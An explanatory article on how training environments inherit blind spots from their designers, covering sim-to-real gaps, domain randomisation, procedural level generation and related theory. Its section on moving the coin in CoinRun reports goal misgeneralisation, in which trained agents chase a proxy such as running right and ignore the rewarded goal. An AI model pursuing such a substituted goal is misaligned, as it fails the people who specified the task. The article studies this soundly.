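# Blind spots that training environments inherit from their designers

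## What is a designer-shaped blind spot?

A designer-shaped blind spot is a class of real situations in which an AI system errs because the people who built its training left those situations out or misrepresented them. The standard example comes from *Discovering Blind Spots in Reinforcement Learning* (Ramakrishnan, Kamar and colleagues, 2018), which describes a hypothetical driving simulator where a car can practise driving, turning and stopping, but which has no ambulances or fire engines. When a car trained there meets its first ambulance on a real road, it confidently keeps driving instead of pulling over, because nothing in its training linked the sight of an ambulance to a different action.

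The example was hypothetical in 2018, but in July 2026 the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) wrote to the developers of driverless cars about a pattern of real cases. Cars had blocked ambulances and firefighters, driven into active emergency scenes, and failed to respond to flashing lights, flares and smoke. NHTSA (2026) wrote that such scenes "are not rare or extreme 'edge cases.'" The agency did not say why the cars fail. The developers certainly know that ambulances exist, and the fault could lie in the sensors, the planning software or the training, so the letter does not prove that any developer's simulator has a gap.

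### Where the author's choices enter

Reinforcement learning is training by scored practice. A system attempts a task many times, a grader (a program, a model or a written rubric) scores each attempt, and an algorithm adjusts the system's internal weights to make the behavior that led to high scores more likely. The result is a policy, a rule for choosing an action in each situation. People design the training environment, which consists of the tasks, the simulated world, the tools and the grader. For a robot, this may be a physics engine with a table and some blocks. For a language model, according to Barber and Denain's industry survey for the research group Epoch AI, it may be a working copy of Excel, a request for a pivot table of revenue by region, and a program that compares the result with a reference solution.

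Synthetic data are training examples that a model produces, rather than ones people collect from the world. *Physical AI* (2026), a monograph from the Shanghai AI Laboratory, also counts the output of physics engines. One system it describes, MimicGen, starts from about 200 human demonstrations of robot tasks, cuts them into segments, fits the segments to new object positions and rejoins them. It runs the results in a simulator and keeps those that succeed, more than 50,000 in all. These recombine the original demonstrators' strategies without adding new ones. They also contain few examples of a robot failing and then recovering, because the filter discards failures.

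In automated red teaming, a generator (any program or model that produces tasks, data or attacks automatically) writes inputs meant to make an existing model fail. A grader picks out the failures, and developers use them as tests or as further training material. The designers decide what counts as a failure, and usually what sort of attack the generator starts with. *SkillMentor* (2026) takes a similar approach, using a "mentor" model to explore a sandbox of software tools and write tasks that probe for an agent's weak points. A penalty for returning to well-covered states spreads the search out, but only across the tools in the sandbox.

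In all of these an author settles what the system can observe, how the world responds to its actions, which tasks come up and how often, and what earns a reward. *Physical AI* sorts the differences between simulation and reality along the same four lines. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *The Sim-to-Real Gap of Foundation Model Agents*, draw up a similar list for agents built on language models. The individual decisions tend to be small and sensible:

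- **Observation.** The designers write the practice queries in English. In figures that Liu and colleagues cite, GPT-5's error rate in calling software tools rose from 13.5% to 28.5% when the instructions came in Chinese, and that of Qwen3-Next-80B from 5.5% to 46.5%. Models often chose the right tool and then filled in its fields in the user's language, where the software expected English.
- **Response.** A simulated tool always answers at once. Real ones time out, or return half a reply.
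- **Tasks.** An episode restarts the moment an object slips from the gripper, which is tidy, and means that the robot never practises picking it up again.
- **Reward.** The success check credits a part for reaching the right depth in its slot, though in a real fixture it would not hold.

Having a model design the environments changes where these choices are made but doesn't eliminate them. *TRACE* (2026) includes a prompt that asks a language model to write new training environments, with blanks for the target skill, for what the trained model currently does wrong, and for "what correct behavior looks like". The person or program that fills in the blanks defines the task for the language model before it starts writing. *From Trainee to Trainer* (2026) describes the usual routine, in which practitioners read logs and failed tests, guess at the model's weaknesses, and redesign the next environment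 by hand. Its own method has the model in training do the redesign. Both the manual routine and this method start from failures that appeared in an existing environment.

### The formal definition

Ramakrishnan and colleagues gave the ambulance case an exact form. Let $S_{sim}$ be the states that the simulator can represent and $S_{real}$ the states of the real world. The simulator has fewer features, so many real states map to the same simulator state. An oracle, meaning a person or a better-informed system that can see the true state, supplies a function $A(s,a)$, which equals 0 if action $a$ is acceptable in state $s$ and 1 if it is not. Let $\pi_{sim}$ be the policy learned in simulation. A simulator state $s_{sim}$ is then a blind spot if

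$$\exists\, s_{real} \in S_{real} \ \text{ such that } \ A(s_{real}, \pi_{sim}(s_{sim})) = 1,$$

where $s_{real}$ is one of the real states that map to $s_{sim}$. In words: among all the real situations that look the same to the policy, at least one makes the learned action unacceptable.

*Blind Spot Detection for Safe Sim-to-Real Transfer* (Ramakrishnan, Kamar and colleagues, 2020) gives an example in which a policy receives the same input for an ambulance and a big white car. The policy has learned to keep driving, which is acceptable for the white car ($A = 0$) but not for the ambulance ($A = 1$), so the shared input is a blind spot. This mapping of different states to the same input is called perceptual aliasing. More practice in the simulator cannot fix the problem, because the policy never receives the information that would separate the two cases. It has to respond to both in the same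 way, and pulling over would only shift the error to big white cars.

A single unacceptable action shows that a state is a blind spot, but even a thousand acceptable ones can't rule it out, because all of them may have come from white cars. Checking where the policy is uncertain doesn't help much either because, as Ramakrishnan and colleagues point out, these errors occur where the system is confident but wrong. The errors also fall in systematic regions, so methods that look for odd, isolated data points are poorly suited to finding them.

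The formula is a little awkward in two ways. First, it doesn't account for frequency, so a once-in-a-century event is enough to make a state a blind spot, and on a strict reading nearly every state would count. The researchers narrow this by concentrating on errors with serious consequences. Second, it covers only situations that the policy can't tell apart, which they acknowledge is one type of blind spot among several. A real car's cameras register an ambulance's lights, but the car may still drive on if no training scene gave it a reason to use that information. The broader term "designer-shaped blind spot" includes that case.

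### Omissions, artefacts and misweighting

An omission is something that matters in the real world but is missing from the training environment. The ambulance is one example, and a robot's battery is a less visible one. *The Reality Gap in Robotics* (Aljalbout, Xing and colleagues, 2025), a review of the differences between simulators and the physical world, notes that simulator builders rarely model batteries, whose behaviour depends on load, temperature and age. A motor's torque scales with its voltage, so when a real robot accelerates hard and the battery's voltage drops, the joint delivers less force than it did in simulation.

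An artefact, by contrast, is a regularity in the training environment that the real world lacks. Many physics engines treat contact between objects as slightly soft because this makes the equations easier to solve. This is harmless for many tasks, but *Physical AI* explains that in a tight insertion, soft contact can let a part slide into place where the real part would jam. Reinforcement learning rewards whatever works in the simulator, so a policy can come to rely on this error to score well.

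In misweighting, the training environment includes a situation but presents it far too rarely or too often. Waymo (2021), the driverless-car company, gave the example of a tailgater at an intersection. In a randomly drawn tailgating scene, the driver behind will probably brake in time. Engineers have to deliberately create the scene worth studying, in which the driver is distracted and doesn't brake in time.

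The ambulance example illustrates all of these. A simulator with no ambulances has an omission. A simulator whose ambulances always flash their lights has an artefact if a policy learns to respond to the lights alone. A simulator in which an ambulance appears once every ten million scenes has misweighted them.

Telling them apart matters because more data affects each very differently. A generator's support is the set of all situations it can produce with more than zero probability. Suppose the inattentive tailgater is in the support and appears in 1 episode out of 10,000, with episodes drawn independently. The chance of seeing at least one tailgater in $n$ episodes is $1-(1-p)^n$, with $p = 0.0001$. That chance is 63% after 10,000 episodes and about 95% after 30,000. A million episodes contain roughly 100 tailgaters. If that is too few to learn from, the designers can run ten million episodes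 or raise $p$.

If the ambulance is outside the generator's support, $p = 0$ and the formula gives $1 - 1^n = 0$ for any number of episodes. Running more episodes can't change that, so somebody has to change the generator. In practice, the distinction between covered and uncovered events is less sharp. If an event has a one-in-a-trillion chance per episode, a billion episodes have about a 0.1% chance of including it, yet a designer could truthfully call it covered.

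With artefacts, extra practice may make things worse. Each attempt is another chance for the training algorithm to find the soft contact. Once a policy exploits it, a pipeline that turns successful attempts into training data copies the flaw into thousands of examples.

### Inability and deliberate exclusions

Many errors have nothing to do with what the designers left out. If the simulator has a realistic number of ambulances that behave realistically, and it correctly rewards pulling over, but the car still reacts too late, then the car is not good enough at the task. The road-vehicle safety standard ISO 21448, which *Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles* (2024) summarises, similarly distinguishes hazards caused by incomplete requirements from those caused by the system's technical limitations. A good way to test whether an omission caused an error is to add the missing situation,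 retrain, and see whether the error goes away, but someone must first suspect what is missing.

Exclusions that designers make knowingly are not blind spots either. Developers of self-driving cars declare an operational design domain, the conditions in which the system is meant to work, and a company that rules out snow knows that its car cannot handle snow. *Practical Solutions for Machine Learning Safety in Autonomous Vehicles* (2019) classifies inputs from outside the declared domain as "unsafe-known" and inputs from outside the training distribution as "unsafe-unknown". A declared exclusion can still hide a blind spot, because the car has to recognise that it has left its domain. Whoever wrote the snow detector may never have considered a sheet of snow sliding off a lorry's roof on a clear day.

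### Looking for what nobody has thought of

ISO 21448 sorts driving scenarios by whether they are known or unknown and whether they are hazardous. *Is Scenario Generation Ready for SOTIF?* (2023) explains that the goal is to shrink the set of unknown hazardous scenarios until the likelihood of encountering one is "sufficiently small". Known hazards are routine to work on. If the hazard is an ambulance, for example, engineers can add one to the scenarios, check the response, and then add more. For unknown hazards, they have to shrink a set whose members they cannot list, and then judge whether what remains is small enough.

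Ordinary quality control does not find a designer's blind spots. *Agentic Environment Engineering for Large Language Models* (Li, Jin and colleagues, 2026), a survey of environments for language-model agents, found that methods for checking an environment's correctness are well established, while methods for checking its diversity, complexity and fidelity remain under-researched. This is roughly what one would expect, because a correctness check compares the environment with its author's intentions, which are written down somewhere, while the other checks need an outside standard.

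More powerful generators help with part of the problem. Waymo (2026) has built a simulator on Genie 3, a Google DeepMind model trained on an enormous collection of videos. It can render situations that the company's cars have never recorded, such as a tornado, a flooded cul-de-sac with floating furniture, an elephant, or a pedestrian in a dinosaur costume. It covers a far wider range of situations than any world built by hand. But engineers steer it with written prompts, driving inputs and scene layouts, and the elephant is in the demonstration because someone thought to ask for it.

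These blind spots are hard to find because nobody on the team has thought of what is missing. A team that had never heard of ambulances could not write a test for them. It could inspect a million simulated scenes and find nothing wrong, since every scene it looked at would be fine. Ramakrishnan and colleagues avoided this problem by using an oracle who could already see the ambulance. For some gaps, there is a proof that nothing inside the environment will reveal them. What a team can learn without such an oracle depends on the environment and on how much evidence the team can get from outside its own work.

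## Can randomising a simulator cover what its designer left out?

Roboticists ran into designers' blind spots early, because it is easy to see when a robot that does well in simulation drives into a real wall. In *Noise and The Reality Gap* (1995), Jakobi, Husbands and Harvey built a careful simulation of the Khepera, a two-wheeled robot just under six centimetres across. They used artificial evolution to find small neural networks that could steer it, repeatedly scoring a population of networks and breeding from the better ones with random changes. They evolved networks with no noise on the simulated sensors and motors, with the amount of noise they had measured on the real robot, and with double that amount. They then ran the best networks on the real Khepera and scored, out of ten, how closely its behaviour matched the simulation.

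Measured noise gave the best match, with averages of 8.0 for avoiding obstacles and 7.8 for seeking a light. The other two settings averaged between 5.4 and 6.8. Each average covers only five networks, and the researchers assigned the scores themselves, so the individual failures are more informative than the scores. One network evolved without noise had learned to circle the room by turning exactly ninety degrees each time. Real wheels never turn exactly ninety degrees, so the real robot drifted off its circuit and hit things. A light-seeking network evolved under double noise had the opposite problem, because it relied on the excess noise. When it faced the lamp squarely, both of its sensors read slightly too low to drive it forward, but in simulation the noise kept pushing the readings over the threshold. The real robot had less noise, so it mostly jittered from side to side.

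### Jakobi's recipe

In *Evolutionary Robotics and the Radical Envelope of Noise Hypothesis*, Jakobi (1997) worked out a general theory from failures like these. No simulation can copy the whole universe, so a designer models only some of the interactions between the robot and its surroundings. Jakobi called these the base set. They might include how the wheels respond to motor signals, or how an infrared sensor responds to a wall. But the simulator still has to return values where the designer modelled nothing, so arbitrary values and processes fill the gaps. Jakobi called these the implementation aspects.

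A controller will transfer to the real robot if it relies only on the base set ("base set exclusive") and tolerates inaccuracies in how the simulator models the base set ("base set robust"). To get the first property, the designer randomly varies all the implementation aspects from one trial to the next, so widely that a controller can score well every time only by ignoring them. To get the second, the designer also varies the base set, but only by roughly as much as the model might be wrong. The variation must occur between trials because a controller can come to rely on noise that is present in every trial, as the jittering light-seeker showed.

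Jakobi's main example is one pixel of a camera on a gantry robot, which had to tell a white triangle from a white square on the black walls of an arena, under lamps that flashed at different rates. A pixel pointing at black wall read from 0 to 13, and one pointing at a white shape read 14 or 15. The base set included those intervals, but a simulator has to return a specific number, and the designer could easily have made every wall pixel read 7. A controller might then evolve to treat 7 as wall and everything else as a target, and under the real lamps, where a patch of wall reads 3 one moment and 12 the next, it would steer at bare wall. So in some trials Jakobi made each pixel's value change over time, in others he made it change as the robot turned, and in others he gave all the wall pixels the same constant value. The trials had only one thing in common, which was that wall pixels stayed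 below 14, so a successful controller had to rely on that.

The results were very good for 1997. On the gantry, the evolved controller reached the triangle in 195 of 200 real trials. Controllers that an earlier team had evolved on the real gantry, without a simulator, had succeeded about 80% of the time, and only in steady lighting. In a second experiment, a Khepera had to remember which side of a corridor a lamp had been on and turn that way at a T-junction. It succeeded in all 60 trials, although the simulator contained no T-junction. Jakobi had instead simulated two plain corridors, moved the robot from one to the other, and randomised the sensor readings wherever the corridors differed from a real junction.

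All of this depends on a list of implementation aspects, and Jakobi wrote that "the hardest part" is identifying them. Most arise by accident while someone is writing the simulator, and they can be subtle. A designer who had never noticed that all the wall pixels had the value 7 would have had no reason to vary them.

No list of implementation aspects can make up for something missing from the base set, because the recipe trains a controller to ignore everything outside that set. That is right for the exact brightness of a wall, but a car must not ignore an ambulance. If the designer left ambulances out of the base set, a controller that fully satisfies both of Jakobi's conditions will still not pull over for one. Jakobi warned that a base set has to be rich enough to support the desired behaviour, but if the simulated task never calls for pulling over, a base set without ambulances will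 look rich enough.

### Domain randomisation

The modern form of the idea is domain randomisation, and *Domain Randomization and Generative Models for Robotic Grasping* (2017) credits Jakobi as its forerunner. The designers list the simulator settings they are unsure about, such as friction, mass, lighting or camera position, and give each a range. At the start of every training episode, the program draws a random value for each setting. The policy trains across the resulting variants and is then used on the real robot without further training.

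Tobin, Fong and colleagues (2017) popularised the method with a vision task in *Domain Randomization for Transferring Deep Neural Networks*. They trained a network only on crude rendered scenes to locate simple objects on a table from a single camera image. They randomised the textures of everything in view (flat colours, gradients and checkerboards), the lights, the camera's position and angle, the image noise, and up to ten distractor objects. They hoped that, with enough variety, "the real world may appear to the model as just another variation." On 480 real photographs, the network located objects to within about 1.5 cm on average, which was accurate enough for a robot to grasp them in clutter. This error was still three to five times the 0.3 to 0.5 cm error on simulated images.

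Tobin and colleagues kept the table at a fixed height, and they gave a good reason in their paper. It is hard to tell a small nearby object from a larger one further away with a single uncalibrated camera, and fixing the height removed the ambiguity. But every simulator has many settings that stay constant, and nobody decided on most of them. Settings that do vary are still limited to the ranges chosen for them. *Unleashing the Agility of Wheeled-Legged Robots for High-Dynamic Reflexive Obstacle Evasion* (2026) describes a robot that jumps out of the way of approaching balls. In training, the robot's inertia varies between 0.5 and 1.5 times its nominal value, and the obstacle starts three to five metres away, so the robot never trains on a ball that first appears at two metres.

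Randomising the wrong thing can make an omission worse. Suppose a driving simulator has no ambulances, and its designers give every vehicle random paint and lights so that the car learns to recognise vehicles whatever their colour. Tobin and colleagues gave every object a random texture in much the same way. The car learns to ignore paint and lights when deciding what to do, but on a real road those features distinguish an ambulance from a big white van.

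### The Rubik's Cube hand

Choosing ranges by hand is slow. If they are too narrow the real robot falls outside them, and if they are too wide the policy may never learn the task. Akkaya, Andrychowicz and colleagues (2019), in *Solving Rubik's Cube with a Robot Hand*, automated the choice at OpenAI with a method they called automatic domain randomisation. The policy trains until its performance passes a threshold, the algorithm widens the ranges, the task gets harder, and the cycle repeats. They used it to train a five-fingered robot hand, entirely in simulation, to turn the faces of a Rubik's Cube. (An ordinary solver program worked out which faces to turn.)

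OpenAI's *Solving Rubik's Cube with a robot hand* (2019) reported that performance on the real hand eventually reached twice the baseline as the randomisation ranges grew, without human tuning. The hand solved the cube 60% of the time, and 20% from the hardest scrambles. The researchers then disturbed it in ways they had never simulated, by putting a rubber glove on it, tying some of its fingers together, and prodding it with a stuffed giraffe. It still completed most of its moves, though it performed below its best.

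Part of the explanation is that the policy was a recurrent network, which carries information forward from one moment to the next. Akkaya and colleagues found signs that, because it had trained on so many simulated hands, the policy used its first few moves in each attempt to infer how the current hand behaved, and then adjusted. It could respond to a gloved hand in the same way, as another hand with unfamiliar friction.

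But the team had also repaired the simulator before randomising it. In their earlier model, the two outer joints of each finger moved about equally for each command. On the real hand, as on a human one, the segment nearer the palm bends first. The team found this mismatch by sending identical commands to the real and simulated hands and comparing the joint positions. They then added a tendon and pulleys to each simulated finger and fitted the new model's settings to the recordings, which improved performance significantly. The automatic method could not have made this repair, because it only widens the ranges of existing settings and the earlier model had no setting for the tendon.

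### The theorem and its assumption

Chen, Hu and colleagues (2021), in *Understanding Domain Randomization for Sim-to-Real Transfer*, asked when randomised training provably works. They model the simulator as a set $\mathcal{U}$ of possible worlds, one for each combination of settings. Each world is a Markov decision process, which means a set of states, a set of actions, a reward for each action in each state, and the probabilities of what happens next. Training draws a world uniformly at random for each episode and doesn't reveal which one it drew. The analysis supposes that training is perfect, so that it returns the policy with the highest average score across $\mathcal{U}$. One world in the set, $\mathcal{M}^*$, is the real one. The loss from training in simulation is

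$$\mathrm{Gap}(\pi) = V^{*}_{\mathcal{M}^*} - V^{\pi}_{\mathcal{M}^*},$$

where $V^{\pi}_{\mathcal{M}^*}$ is the total reward that policy $\pi$ can expect in the real world over $H$ steps, and $V^{*}_{\mathcal{M}^*}$ is what the best possible policy for the real world would get. The worst possible gap is about $H$, the loss of nearly everything. A gap that grows more slowly than $H$ means that the loss per step shrinks towards zero over a long run.

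| Conditions on the set of worlds | Growth of the gap with $H$ |
|---|---|
| Finitely many worlds, each pair clearly different somewhere | at most $\log^3 H$ |
| Finitely many worlds, some perhaps nearly identical | about $\sqrt{H}$ |
| Infinitely many worlds, with similar scores in worlds close to the real one | about $\sqrt{H}$, divided by the chance of drawing such a world |
| A very large set without that similarity, or worlds with states that the system can't get back from | up to $H$ |

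If the total reward lost over $H$ steps grows as $\sqrt{H}$, then, leaving constants aside, a run of 10,000 steps loses about 1% of the available reward and a run of a million steps about 0.1%. This is a strong result for a policy trained only in simulation. The policy needs memory to achieve it, because it can't work out which world it is in from the present moment alone.

A short argument links average performance to real performance. Suppose that some policy loses at most $C$ in every one of $M$ worlds. (Proving that such a policy exists is the hard part.) Randomised training finds the policy with the best average score, so that policy's average loss is also at most $C$, and its losses across all $M$ worlds add up to at most $MC$. Since no loss can be negative, its loss in any single world is at most $MC$. This bound covers the real world, which is one of the $M$.

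If the real world is not one of the $M$, its loss is not part of the sum, so the theorem gives no bound on how the policy does there. In the version for infinitely many worlds, the main term of the bound is divided by the probability that training draws a world close to the real one. If misweighting makes such worlds ten times rarer, that term grows tenfold, and if their probability is zero, the bound is infinite. A policy scores nearly the same in worlds with nearly the same dynamics, so leaving out the real world may do little harm if training includes one close to it, but someone has to establish how close it is.

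Chen and colleagues state the assumption openly. They support it by noting that engineers usually start by building a simulator close to the real system and calibrating it, so that the randomised versions "can cover the real-world variability". That is an engineering judgement, and the mathematics depends on it. The worlds in $\mathcal{U}$ also share the same states and actions, so if the simulator has no state containing an ambulance, the real world is outside $\mathcal{U}$ however wide the ranges for friction and fog are.

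A small gap also doesn't rule out a serious blind spot, because the gap measures average reward. Suppose a drive lasts a million steps, each worth at most one point, and an ambulance is present for 20 of them. Handling the ambulance completely wrong loses up to 20 points, while the $\sqrt{H}$ term alone allows a loss of about 1,000.

### Wrong numbers and wrong equations

The assumption fails in practice mainly because a simulator's equations can be wrong, as well as its parameter values. Aljalbout and colleagues distinguish parameter errors, such as a wrong value for friction or mass, from modelling errors, such as treating a flexible arm as rigid.

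Randomising a parameter can't fix a wrong equation. For example, suppose a simulated motor produces a torque of $k$ times the command it receives, with $k$ drawn at random between 0.7 and 1.3, and the real motor responds the same way but 10 milliseconds late. The two agree while the command is steady. But if the command flips between $+1$ and $-1$ every 10 milliseconds, the real torque always points the opposite way from the simulated one, and no positive value of $k$ can reproduce that. The designers have to add a delay to the model before they can randomise its length.

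The standard cases come from legged robots. According to He and Xu's *What Transfers in Robot Learning?* (2026), a survey of 232 works, Tan and colleagues found in 2018 that randomising the dynamics was not enough to get a four-legged robot walking outside the simulator. They first had to improve the model of its actuators, the motors that drive its joints, and then randomised only the remaining uncertainty. In 2019 Hwangbo and colleagues replaced hand-written actuator equations with a neural network. Policies trained in the corrected simulator worked without further training on the real ANYmal, a four-legged robot, which could even get up after a fall.

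Actuators are easy to model incorrectly. Aljalbout and colleagues note that in most simulators, a motor delivers torque instantly and in proportion to the command. Real motors lag, have dead zones where small commands do nothing, and drive gears with play in them. The manufacturer's control software often adds filters that users can't inspect. Fitting the simulator's parameters to measurements, called system identification, may not help when the equations have the wrong form. One remedy is a residual model, a network trained on real recordings to correct the simulator's predictions. It can capture an effect that nobody has identified, such as odd flexing in a joint, provided that the effect occurs in the recordings.

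Studies of randomisation can have the same weakness as the simulators. *How Should a Simulation-to-Reality Transfer Budget Be Spent?* (2026) compares measuring a system more precisely with randomising it more broadly, and favours measuring first. "Reality" in that experiment was a second simulator running the same equations, so neither method had to deal with a wrong equation. The paper acknowledges this. It describes structural mismatch (friction nobody modelled, play in the gears, delays, contact) as the dominant error in real transfers, and predicts that broad randomisation will be most useful there, but does not test that prediction.

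### Surviving what nobody modelled

Policies trained with enough variation often survive effects that no designer put in. Jakobi's T-junction experiment is an early example. The simulated corridors were between 13 and 23 cm wide, but the robot got through a real corridor 11 cm wide on all twenty tries. The gantry was in poor mechanical condition, with a warped mirror, loose drive belts, and rollers that slid instead of rolling. Jakobi modelled none of these faults in detail. He randomised the camera angles, wheel speeds and momentum by a modest amount, and that was enough. However, he knew about the faults and chose the variations with them in mind, whereas OpenAI's team had made no such allowance for the giraffe.

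In a more recent case from 2024, reported by He and Xu, a policy trained in randomised simulation on histories of its own observations and actions walked a humanoid robot called Digit outdoors and coped with disturbances without any change to its weights. Aljalbout and colleagues say that transfer can succeed without an exact copy of the real dynamics, as long as the policy tolerates the difference.

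In the successful cases, the unmodelled effect seems to have reached the policy through something the designers had already varied, and to have called for the same sort of response. A prod from a giraffe moves the cube and the fingers, but the policy had plenty of practice at recovering from unexpected positions of both, and it still needed to turn the cube. Jakobi made the related point that a controller that constantly corrects itself can absorb errors without information about their cause. An ambulance differs from the successful cases in both respects, because it reaches the car as a pattern in an image and calls for an action the car would not otherwise take.

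Soft materials are a harder test because their behaviour depends on properties that a camera can't see. In a 2018 study that He and Xu describe, a policy trained with randomised visuals and dynamics succeeded on a real robot about 90% of the time at the easiest cloth task, but only about 40% at folding a cloth diagonally and about 47% at hanging it up. He and Xu compared four cloth projects and found that changing what was transferred, such as using a flinging motion instead of a complete policy, narrowed the gap between simulation and reality the most, while increasing the randomisation narrowed it the least. They add that the ranking isn't firm because the projects share no benchmark.

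The evidence for robustness is also weaker than the videos make it look. He and Xu graded one central claim from each of 185 papers on transfer in robot learning, a broader field than simulation alone. Only 15 of the claims had both a controlled comparison and a measure of how much the results varied, and He and Xu found no independent replication that met their definition.

### Current practice

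Few teams now rely on randomisation alone. Aljalbout and colleagues give a general recipe: build a simulation, reduce the known differences from reality, train the policy to tolerate the rest, test it on the real system, then adjust the simulator and retrain. They also describe ways to check the simulator, such as measuring how well simulated scores predict real ones. The first step is to design a simulation that "represents all variables relevant for the target application". In Jakobi's terms, this means choosing a rich enough base set, but the recipe includes no method for choosing one. Testing on the real system can expose a missing variable only if that variable affects the test results.

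Designers still choose randomisation ranges largely by trial and error, according to He and Xu. *Can Context Bridge the Reality Gap?* (2025) cites experiments in which randomising the camera's position helped a controller transfer, but too much randomisation could hinder it. *World Translation* (2026) describes a general trade-off in which randomisation and system identification each give up either some of the policy's performance or the ability to model anything outside a structure fixed in advance. Some methods set the ranges using recordings from the real robot, which provide evidence beyond the designers' own assumptions.

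Language models have taken over part of the designers' work. Eureka, a 2024 system, has a language model write the reward function as code, review the training results, and revise the code. Its reward functions outperformed those of human experts on 83% of 29 simulated tasks, with an average normalised improvement of 52%. A successor, DrEureka, also has the model choose the randomisation settings. He and Xu report that DrEureka matched human-designed pipelines and trained a four-legged robot to balance on a yoga ball, a task for which no hand-tuned solution existed. They consider it an open question whether such systems can make safety-critical choices.

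A language model has read about far more machines than any one engineer has worked on, so it may well suggest varying something the team would have forgotten. But a range has to refer to a setting that the simulator contains. If the simulator treats the battery as a perfect source of power, no one can include voltage drop in a list of ranges. A coding agent could add a battery model, and would probably do it well if someone asked. Eureka's loop of training and revision would not prompt it to, because no training run fails for lack of voltage in a simulator with a perfect battery.

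## What do procedurally generated worlds and tasks leave out?

Domain randomisation varies the settings of a world someone has already built. Procedural generation uses a program to build the world itself, so a system can train on a new maze or obstacle course in every episode.

A level generator consists of rules, parameters and a random seed. The rules determine what a level can contain and how the pieces fit together. For example, they might require that the floor runs from left to right and that no gap is too wide to jump. The parameters set quantities within those rules, such as how often enemies appear. The seed is a whole number that starts a random-number generator, whose output determines everything else, so the same seed always gives the same level if the rules and parameters are unchanged.

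*Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (Cobbe, Klimov and colleagues, 2018) introduced a generator of this kind for CoinRun, a simple platform game. The generator picks a difficulty from 1 to 3, then the number of sections, their length and height, and the frequency of obstacles. It has $2^{32}$ (about 4.3 billion) possible seeds. The character starts at the far left, and the only reward comes from collecting the coin at the far right.

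A smaller invented game shows how little we can learn from such a number. Suppose a level has ten sections in a row, and the author has written nine kinds of section (three lengths, each with a gap, an enemy or nothing). That gives $9^{10}$, or about 3.5 billion, different levels. The author always puts the coin at the end of the last section, because the level finishes there. The coin has one possible position, so it multiplies the count by one. Everything else that never varies, such as the strength of gravity or the fact that no enemy can fly, also multiplies it by one, so the total stays the same however many things the author fixed.

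### How many levels?

For a time, researchers mainly asked how many levels an agent needed to train on. Agents trained on 100 levels of the game CoinRun solved 99% of those levels but only 67% of new ones, because they had largely memorised the training levels. With 16,000 training levels, the better of two network designs solved about 98% of both old and new levels. *Leveraging Procedural Generation to Benchmark Reinforcement Learning* (Cobbe, Hesse and colleagues, 2019) extended the work to Procgen, a set of 16 generated games that includes CoinRun. Agents needed as many as 10,000 training levels before they scored as well on new levels as on the ones they had trained on. Those agents were small networks that started from random weights, so the counts are now mostly of historical interest.

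Cobbe and colleagues wrote that an agent has to learn "a policy that is robust across all axes of variation" to master any of these games. However, CoinRun did not vary the coin's position along the level.

### Moving the coin

Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained agents on 100,000 CoinRun levels where the coin was always against the wall at the right-hand end. They then moved the coin to random reachable places. The agents still jumped the gaps and dodged the enemies, but they generally went straight past the coin to the end of the level.

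This is called goal misgeneralisation, where a system keeps its abilities in a new situation but pursues something other than what the reward was for. The grader correctly gave 10 points for the coin and none for anything else. But in every training level, running right led to the coin, so the reward could not distinguish between an agent that aimed for the coin and one that aimed to run right. The agent relied on the coin's fixed position, which was an artefact of the training levels.

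The team also tested what the agent had learned instead. When they made the end wall permeable, the agent went through it and kept running right in all 114 trials that reached the wall. The critic, the part of the system that estimates future reward, gave its highest estimates just before the wall, and whether a coin was visible made no discernible difference. So two parts of the system had learned different substitutes for the coin. The coin still had some effect on the agent, which missed it less often than an agent that ran right and ignored coins would have.

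Placing the coin randomly in just 2% of training levels made the agent go for it far more reliably, and more variation helped further. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) reports a replication in which agents trained with coins anywhere in the last 20% of the level could cope with coins anywhere in the level. So a designer may not have to cover the full range, but it is hard to know in advance how much variation is enough. In a maze game where the cheese was originally always in the top right corner, Langosco and colleagues gradually widened the area where it could appear, and agents kept heading for the corner until the area was quite large.

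Including the right objects in the wrong proportions can cause similar failures. In another of their games, agents collected keys to open chests and earned reward only for the chests. Every training level had both objects, but twice as many chests as keys, so every key was useful. When the team reversed the ratio, the agents took detours to collect every key before opening the last chests, although half the keys were useless.

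It is harder to predict which shared feature an agent will pick up. Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to find a yellow line in a maze, then made it choose between a red line and a yellow gem. It chose the yellow gem 89% of the time. Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, found that shape usually mattered more than colour. They trained 108 agents to reach objects such as a red cross and tested them on 276 pairs of objects. A single score per object predicted which of two objects an agent would favour in about 90% of held-out pairs. Goals learned early in training also persisted after an agent had trained on a different goal. Brown and Young's model predicts such preferences from an agent's training history, which might one day help designers foresee which regularity a system will rely on. But they could list the candidate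 features because their objects differed only in colour and shape.

### Why held-out levels don't help

The usual safeguard is to test an agent on levels it has never seen. These held-out levels normally come from the same generator, which makes them useless for finding a feature that all its levels share. Let $\pi_{coin}$ be a policy that goes to the coin and $\pi_{right}$ one that runs right, equally skilled otherwise. Let $V(\pi;\theta)$ be the reward that policy $\pi$ can expect on level $\theta$. If the coin is at the right-hand end of every level, the two policies earn the same on each, so over $n$ test levels their average difference is

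$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\big[V(\pi_{coin};\theta_i)-V(\pi_{right};\theta_i)\big]=0$$

for every $n$. Held-out levels do detect memorisation. An agent that scores 98% on both old and new levels has clearly learned more than a list of levels, but it could still be either of these policies.

Misweighted features are only a little easier to catch this way. If a coin moves in 1 level out of 10,000, a test of 1,000 levels probably won't include a level where it moves. If the test does include one, missing the coin there would lower the score by only 0.1%.

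Levels from a source other than the training generator are a better test. Cobbe and colleagues cite a 2018 study by Justesen and colleagues, who found that agents' performance on human-designed levels depended strongly on which generator had produced their training levels.

### Plotting what a generator makes

Game researchers have a method for examining a generator's output as a whole. In *Analyzing the Expressive Range of a Level Generator*, Smith and Whitehead (2010) generate thousands of levels, score each one on two measures, and plot the scores as a heat map. Peaks show what the generator makes often, and holes show what it rarely or never makes.

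They tried this on Launchpad, their own generator for platform games, by plotting 10,000 levels on two measures. These were linearity, or how closely the platforms follow a straight line, and leniency, or how few ways the level has to hurt the player. The levels were unexpectedly skewed heavily towards straight ones. They think a small late change caused this by making the generator slightly more likely to repeat a component it had just used. They had added it because the early levels lacked recognisable patterns, but repeated upward jumps form a staircase, which counts as a straight line. Without the analysis, they wrote, they "never would have realized such a minor change had such far-reaching effects".

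This is a success because the designers found an unintended bias in their own work without outside data. They also listed kinds of levels that Launchpad could not make, such as those where the player turns around, chooses between routes or searches for hidden areas. They knew this from thinking about the algorithm. The plot could not show it, because a level with a hidden room can be as straight and as lenient as one without.

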